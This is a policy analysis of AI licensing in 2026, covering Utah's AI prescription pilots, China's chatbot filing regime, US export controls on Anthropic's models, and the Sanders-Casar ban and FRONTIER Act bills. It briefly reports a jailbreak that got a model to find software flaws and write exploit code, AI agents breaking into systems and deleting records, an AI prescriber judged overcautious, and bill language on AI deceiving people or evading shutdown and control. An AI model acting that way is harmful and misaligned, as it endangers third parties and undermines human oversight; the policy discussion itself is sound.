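Other doctors want a federal license. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade* mentions a proposal by Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter for an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the US health department. They think licensing matters most for medical AI that sets its own goals and carries out plans unsupervised. A national license would avoid a weakness of the Cicero model, under which a state must generally accept companies licensed by another state unless the other state's rules are materially less protective.

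### Utah's prescription pilots

A 2024 Utah statute lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign "regulatory mitigation agreements," in which the state promises not to enforce certain laws against a named company during a trial. The agreement works much like a temporary operator's license, because without it the company would be breaking state law.

In January 2026, Utah announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the country's first state-approved program of its kind. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled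 it does not plan to intervene.

A patient proves their identity and chooses a drug that a clinician has prescribed. The AI checks the earlier prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and recommends whether to renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. In the first phase, a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

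*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, reports early results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases it flagged a need for more information, such as a lab test, and doctors found it too cautious in 31% of them. For every 1,000 requests, these rates imply about 65 renewals that a doctor would not have approved and 87 delays that a doctor thought unnecessary. A disagreement does not prove that a patient would have been harmed. The figures come from a limited number of cases and from doctors taking part in the program, but the 65 disputed renewals are a good reason to keep requiring a doctor's approval for now.

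In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the state sent the next day. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should have to consult patients' existing health records. The state kept the program but removed two drugs from the program's list.

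Utah announced three more medical pilots in October. One, from Nolla Health, lets AI write a first prescription for acne. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight creams and gels, and that each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. Nolla met with the licensing board before getting approval, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

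A physician checks the prescriptions of Nolla's first 100 patients before they go out, and reviews those of the next 400 weekly, after they go out. From then on, a physician has to check only 10% of prescriptions, once a month. If the AI then writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and makes five serious mistakes, a 10% sample has about a 59% chance of missing all five. That may be acceptable for acne cream, where the likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be a weak check on drugs that can kill.

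The other two pilots are August AI's app for refilling prescriptions and Expect Fitness's exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) notes that August AI can refill only non-controlled drugs, and only for stable adults. Both companies need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. Utah can therefore tighten or loosen its supervision in stages without changing the law.

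According to the National Law Review, an agreement can include restitution to users, fines, and a cure period, which gives a company time to correct a violation before the state penalizes it. Restitution could compensate a patient who fainted after the AI wrongly renewed a blood pressure drug. If the patient fainted while driving and hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian would have to sue because they were not a user.

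## Government control of model release in China and the United States, 2023 to 2026

China and the United States already control which AI models the public can use. Since 2023, Chinese providers have had to complete a security assessment and a government filing before opening a chatbot to the public. The United States has no such requirement, but in June 2026 its government forced two Anthropic models off the market and asked OpenAI to hold back another model.

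### China's filing system

China first applied this approach to recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose a user's next video. Since March 2022, providers of algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilize people have had to file them with the government and carry out a security assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI law (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services extended these duties to chatbots and image generators on August 15, 2023.

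The company that offers the service submits the filing, including its security assessment, to the local internet regulator, which reviews the service and passes the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model needs only a local registration. Filing works as pre-release approval, because a service that needs it cannot lawfully open to the public until the regulator accepts the filing.

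A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the test. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values," such as calls to overthrow the state
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as leaking trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation
- unreliable answers in fields that need accuracy, such as medicine

The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and draws at least 1,000 of them for the assessment. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. A national standard based on this one took effect in November 2025.

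The fourth group protects some third parties, such as non-users whom a chatbot falsely accuses of crimes. But the tests examine a model's answers, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a shop's records. The pass mark is also lenient, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filed services by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert lists 72 more for March and April. That makes 868 filed services, along with 530 registered apps. These counts include only successful applications, and without knowing how many failed or how long the successful ones took,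 it is hard to tell how strict the regulators are.

Regulators can warn a provider that breaks the rules, order it to correct the problem, and suspend the service if it refuses or the violation is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. In June 2025, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI apps, agents and other products in the first stage of a campaign. Its targets included unfiled services and products that broke other rules, such as tools for faking a person's face or voice.

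The Interim Measures do not cover companies and research institutes that use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and run agents inside the company without filing anything. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill has a similar gap.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

The American government became more interested in controlling releases after April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be released "after they've been proven safe." Some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI," according to Tech Policy Press.

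The order President Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models."

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered, give the government access to it, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The government could get access up to 30 days before the partners did. The public might have to wait longer than that because the partners come first, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

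Under Section 3(c), the framework does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what agencies can do under that section, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using its existing powers under export law. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

### The June export controls

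Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners to use in defending computer systems.

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone.

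Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards.

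Researchers at Amazon had found the technique. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

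Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the action before a House committee in July. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the action "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, assesses models. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers provided little support for an emergency order.

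On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of organizations from the license requirement for Mythos, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and public access to Fable resumed the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on standards for future releases. The government can restore the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," but Spencer Fane notes that the exact commitments remain undisclosed.

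### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

The Commerce Department sends private letters telling companies that they need a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department had not previously sent a letter covering every foreign national.

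Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two further problems. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if it involved no transfer of code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

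Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada who used Fable, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Such cases are difficult because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The government also withdrew the controls within three weeks, so a court might decide that there was nothing left to resolve.

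### OpenAI's limited preview

The government never sent OpenAI a similar order. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

OpenAI began the preview on June 26. Quartz (2026) reports that 20 partners were to get access, and that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer." OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* presents the delay as the best route to a wide release but argues that such a process should not become the long-term default. It warns that the delay keeps useful tools from people who defend computer systems.

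On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, the administration approved a broad release. OpenAI's delay was shorter than Anthropic's, but because OpenAI had agreed to a request, it had no order to challenge in court, even if it agreed because it feared one. Anthropic's customer could at least ask a judge to overturn a written directive.

### The August framework and what followed

An official told CBS News in early August that the voluntary framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026), but the White House did not publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that in September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its publication. Large companies had read the framework, but the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

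Secrecy is a particular problem for developers that want to publish a model's weights. They need to know the rules before release, because they cannot recall the weights afterward.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it let companies share models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable's safeguards before its launch.

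The administration has since added more voluntary commitments. Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29, promising internal controls and outside auditors. On December 3, officials met the signatories and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by January 31, 2027.

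Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by early February. Its charter proposes considering whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report hacking incidents and security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton wants developers to take responsibility for agents that break into websites. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). A reporting duty could help the websites' owners learn what happened, which June's release controls did nothing to ensure.

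### Why critics call this licensing

People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI have described these events as de facto licensing. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls them "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" and recommends replacing it with mandatory safety standards. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, proposes letting a president restrict a model temporarily, but with much stronger checks. Spencer Fane's lawyers are mainly worried about businesses that lose a model they depend on.

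The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the US government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when everyone else can use it. An administration with no published rules could give one political party a new model before an election and withhold it from the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

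Developers also face pressure to join the voluntary framework. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, points out that the test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out. The government also helps choose the early partners, and a developer that stays out may lose valuable customers to one that takes part. Reddy thinks a company is unlikely to decline after what happened to Anthropic.

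The administration says participation is voluntary, and OpenAI described its own preview that way, according to Fortune (2026). Kessler also told the committee that other departments do not need to review letters like the one to Anthropic, as they do license applications. He did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. An agency that learns of a dangerous flaw may need to act faster than it can write a rule.

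In the same hearing, Kessler weakened the claim that the framework is voluntary. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. A company that stays out could lose its right to serve foreign customers, so it has good reason to treat the program as compulsory.

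Some critics suspect that the government singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, after Anthropic objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had no such dispute and still had to delay a model, which suggests that officials had a broader concern about hacking. But the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution, while it only made a request to OpenAI. If the government published its criteria, it would be easier to tell whether it treated the companies differently because of their models or because of politics.

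In practice the developer holds the permission, as it would under the frontier licenses that companies proposed in 2023. It is unclear what a company would have to do to lose its permission. Competitors cannot use Anthropic's undisclosed commitments to predict how officials will treat their own models.

Third parties have no stated role, but they may benefit because the executive order gives early access to organizations that protect critical infrastructure and creates a clearinghouse for fixing software flaws. A rural hospital might repair its systems before criminals get a model that can attack them. But the order does not require anyone to tell the hospital's patients about a breach or compensate them for it. Holding back a model can also leave people less safe if it keeps defenders from finding flaws that attackers already know about.

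### What a statutory license would add

A licensing statute could keep the government's power to stop a dangerous release while limiting how officials use it.

| | Anthropic in June 2026 | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Unpublished | Published capability limits and safeguards |
| Reasons | A general risk of foreign military use | Written findings about the particular model |
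| Deadlines | About 90 minutes to comply, and no end date | An emergency suspension that expires unless the agency proves its case |
| Appeal | No process in the letters | A prompt hearing, then review by a court |

If a law had allowed the agency to suspend Fable immediately, but for only 14 days, the agency would have given Anthropic the Amazon report on June 12, along with its reasons for thinking the jailbreak dangerous. Anthropic would have replied with its tests of other models. By June 26 the agency would have had to convince an independent hearing officer that the jailbreak gave attackers an ability they could not easily get elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the agency would probably have lost and Fable would have returned. If the Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak that unlocked most of the model's hacking skills, the suspension could have continued.

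This would have saved Anthropic only a few days. The larger gain would have been a public decision explaining how serious a jailbreak must be, which OpenAI and other developers could have used before their next release.

Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale that could form part of such a standard. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same work. But ARI warns against letting developers write the rules that bind them, and wants government to have the final say on standards. An agency could start from the industry's scale and set the limits itself.

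Some criteria may have to stay secret, because a detailed list of hacking tests could help attackers or let a developer train its model to pass. Salvador's design for frontier licensing would limit secrecy to the regulator's choice of checks. China's standard similarly includes the risks and the pass marks but not every question. A judge could examine any remaining classified evidence in private, although judges often defer to the government on national security.

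The statute also needs a rule for when the agency misses a deadline. Automatic approval, like the provisional license in the Cicero Institute's model act, could allow a dangerous model to be released by accident, while letting the agency wait indefinitely would restore the discretion the statute was meant to limit. A better rule would require the agency to ask a court for more time and explain why it needs it.

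California's driverless car permits show that a regulator can suspend a permit quickly and still give its holder a right to be heard. Anthropic asked for something similar, a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process for blocking unsafe releases. A U.S. federal license that required testing models for political content, as China's does, would face much greater constitutional obstacles than one that required testing only for hacking ability.

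These procedures mainly protect developers and their customers. A shopkeeper whose records an agent deletes gains little from the developer's right to appeal, and could be worse off if a license helped the developer defend itself in court. ARI would prevent that by denying licensed companies any immunity or presumption against liability. The bills introduced in Congress after the summer's break-ins would replace the June arrangements in different ways. To protect bystanders, the law would still need to require prompt notice of an incident and enough insurance to cover their losses.

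## Bills in Congress and state laws after the agent break-ins of 2026

When the federal government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, no statute set out when it could do so. Two bills introduced over the next three months proposed such a law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require frontier developers to get permission before they build or release a model. The FRONTIER Act would let developers work without permission, but it would license the organizations that check them and allow the government to stop a model in an emergency. It grew out of a draft released on June 4, before the agent break-ins. The sponsors of the ban cited the break-ins as a reason to act.

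### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on September 3. Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a company would need the department's authorization to develop or distribute an advanced model, and its approval before deploying each one. A company that broke the law could lose its authorization. The bill therefore combines a true license with pre-release approval. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work, according to Roll Call's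 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The House bill covers models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the head of the department would adjust that threshold every year. If computing kept getting cheaper at the rate Salvador reported in 2024, a training run of that size would cost about $8 million in 2026, so the license requirement would apply to far more than the largest companies. Wilkins reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) that developers would have to give the department complete access to their computer systems and data centers. The department could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, modified or disabled.

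Advanced development would stop until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The Standard describes a pause in which nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. Read literally, this would stop a developer from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw. The length of the pause would also depend heavily on the president, who appoints the department's head and could end the pause early by issuing weak rules or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

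The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include a system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. By September 23 they had narrowed this to a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains, according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both definitions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity or overthrowing the government. Under the first definition, a model that only equals people at many tasks could have been illegal.

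The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, also lists evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks.

This part could affect models already in use. A chatbot can deceive someone without being superintelligent, and agents had already broken into computers in the summer. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide does not expect it to prohibit every existing chatbot. But someone would have to decide how much deception or hacking ability is too much. A department with that much discretion could threaten almost any developer, as it could under ControlAI's ban on AI that helps develop other AI.

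### Prison, dissolution and ten-year bans

The sponsors call the heaviest penalty for companies the "corporate death penalty." MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company would have to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation.

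Dissolution, like revocation, is hard to carry out against a developer whose models run in hospitals and banks. The department would probably use milder options first, such as disconnecting one system.

Prison avoids the problem of limited assets, because a person can serve a sentence however little money they have. Executives, other decision-makers and people acting outside any company could face up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly violated the law. Sanders and Casar compare this penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

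Employees who don't make the decisions could instead be banned from the AI industry for ten years, according to HK01. The ban would stop engineers from a dissolved company from doing the same work for a new one.

Suppose an engineer would lose $200,000 by refusing to work on an unapproved training run, and earns $300,000 a year more in AI than they could elsewhere. A ten-year ban from AI work would cost them $3 million, so refusing is the better financial choice if the chance of a ban exceeds one in fifteen.

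Engineers also have to know that the work is illegal. Someone who cleans training data may not know whether the department approved the model, or that the model will cross the threshold. A licensing board could teach engineers what to ask and investigate their answers, but the department would deal with most engineers only after something had gone wrong. A fair ban would need to exempt people who reasonably believed their employer had permission, and protect those who reported that it did not.

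The bill is meant to prevent harm to people outside the company, but the sponsors' summary includes no insurance requirement, compensation fund or right to sue for those who are harmed. If the government seized a dissolved company's assets, little might be left for people the company had injured, unless the law gave their claims priority over the government's.

### The dispute over the ban

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These employees know the technology well and have little to gain from the bill, which could eliminate their jobs. Their support shows that some insiders are very worried, but it doesn't show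 how many of their colleagues agree. Casar also argued that no other industry may set safety limits based on its own tolerance for risk.

Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the bill "a profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF (2026)). The pause would delay such benefits, and a long one could lead to deaths. Castro's objection is weaker against the permanent ban, since a medical model does not have to outperform people at most tasks to find a drug.

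Some AI safety advocates also had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach." He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China.

China is the hardest problem for the pause. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but American developers would have to stop without waiting for either. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to this. If Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only a few months, a year's pause could put Chinese developers ahead unless they stopped too. Sanders answered that Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. But an AI treaty would have to cover software, which is far easier to hide than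 a missile.

Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece on a conservative site, accepts that advanced AI could be dangerous but warns that a federal regulator might be incompetent or political. It cites losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak as evidence of incompetence, but admits that they prove little about AI. Its warning about politics is stronger. Critics of the June restrictions on Anthropic had made the same complaint about a Republican administration. The department would be led by a cabinet secretary who answers to the president, so it would be easier to turn against a disfavored company than the independent, two-party commission that ControlAI proposed.

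### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It began as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have gone to as many as eight House committees if they had filed it as one bill. They split the draft so that each committee could consider the part it was responsible for (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

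The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give developers more duties as they grow. It would measure their size by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents |
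| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish a safety plan, and hire an auditor every year to check that the company follows it |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization to judge whether the plan is good enough |

A developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A company could spend $10 billion on a frontier model, sell nothing, and have no duty to register or be audited. It would not have to publish a report until it gave outsiders access to the model. The bill covers internal use once a company has enough revenue, but the revenue test exempts the kind of laboratory that might run a powerful model only for itself.

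The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to reach a dangerous capability with less computation, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file that identifies its owners, offices and contacts. This is a registration requirement rather than a license. The company files the statement, pays a fee and goes on a public list, and the bill gives the Under Secretary no safety grounds for removing it. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1% of the average yearly spending of the smallest company in this tier.

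### The standard the verifier applies

A verification organization would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate "to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. The worked example of the $2 billion firm shows how this standard differs from an ordinary safety rule. That firm ran a 1% risk of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $100 million precaution would have halved the risk.

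If the firm's model brought benefits of $600 million, it would pass without the precaution, because the benefits exceed the $500 million of expected harm. The firm could lawfully refuse to spend $100 million to prevent $250 million of harm. But if the benefits were $200 million, the model would fail even with the precaution. An ordinary license would have let the firm continue, leaving society worse off. The FRONTIER Act's test is therefore good at identifying models that should not exist, but it does little to make worthwhile ones safer. A better standard would also require every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs.

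The test also shares a weakness with Tutt's drug-style approval. A model could pass because it benefits its users, even if the risks fall on other people.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an agent wiped the records of 10,000 shops at a cost of $50,000 each, the loss would be $500 million, half the property-damage threshold.

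Smaller accidents could still trigger a duty to report. A developer has 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about a "critical safety incident," which includes theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police within 24 hours. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could decide that an agent deleting a shop's records was an ordinary malfunction.

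The shopkeeper could also send in a report, but the Under Secretary would only have to review reports from developers. The reporting rules don't require anyone to tell the shopkeeper whose agent it was. Congress and the president would get a yearly summary, with names removed, starting in 2028.

### Emergency orders

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, after which the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

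The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. It could demand a quick hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal court in Washington. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. These are most of the protections Anthropic lacked in June. The main omission is a published limit on model capabilities, so developers would still have to guess what would lead to an order.

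The word "imminent" may protect developers less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A secretary could argue that any model that creates such a chance today poses a present risk, even if no disaster is near. Developers would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless, and a court would have to decide between the two readings.

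The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic, which the Commerce Department justified by the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models. An official could claim that this was a different reason from catastrophic risk. To prevent this, Congress would also have to limit the use of export law against models.

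Violating an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day per violation, and a willful violation would be a crime. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford the fine for one violation. The criminal penalty is the more serious threat to its executives.

Anthropic has drafted a proposal that defines catastrophe similarly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would require a judge to approve an order before it took effect, while the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and defend the order afterward. A judge would catch an unfounded order before it did any damage, but judges know little about AI, and the government might lose hours it needed. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge to approve anything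 longer.

### Licensing the checker

Only the verification organizations would need a license under the FRONTIER Act. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would get developers to fix problems, and how its methods would keep up with new models. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on individual licenses.

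At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the developer could not edit it first. A senior member of the verifier's staff would sign the report to certify that it was accurate and left out nothing important. The signature resembles an engineer's seal, but the license belongs to the organization, so the signer would not risk losing a personal one.

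The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of a verifier that submitted a misleading plan, failed to follow its plan in an important way, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified had inadequate protections, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report what they find. It may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every possible defect, which would make the serious ones harder to notice.

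Licensing verifiers has several advantages over licensing developers. The government would need to judge only a few organizations' methods, not every model. A backlog at its office would not delay a model's release. The government could also close a bad verifier without switching off a model that hospitals use. Since nobody would need permission to publish a model, licensing verifiers is less likely than a frontier license to count as a prior restraint on speech.

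Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, adds that competing verifiers can improve their tests as the science changes, while a law would fix one method. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants the verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes." Hadfield and Clark made a similar case for private regulators in 2023.

Outcomes are a poor guide to a verifier's work when disasters are rare. A careless verifier that approves a developer with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. With five such clients, it still has about a 60% chance. For most of that time, its record would look as good as a careful verifier's, so the government would have to repeat some of the tests itself and study near misses. That takes much of the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to supply.

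The main drawback of licensing verifiers instead of developers is that the government has less control over developers. If a verifier's license were revoked, the company it had approved would only have to find another verifier. A developer that failed to hire a verifier or give it access to records would face fines of up to $1 million a day per violation, but it would not lose the right to train models. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to set the rules for when a developer must carry out a verifier's recommendations. If those rules are weak, a developer could receive a report of serious problems every six months and change nothing until the danger counted as imminent.

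Fathom itself raises a version of this objection. It wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." The government could do that if it had the power to block a developer's next training run until the developer fixed a reported defect, but that power would also bring the bill much closer to a license for developers.

A very large developer would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. If the bill became law in early 2027 and the first such license followed a year later, the duty would begin in early 2029.

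### Who pays the checker

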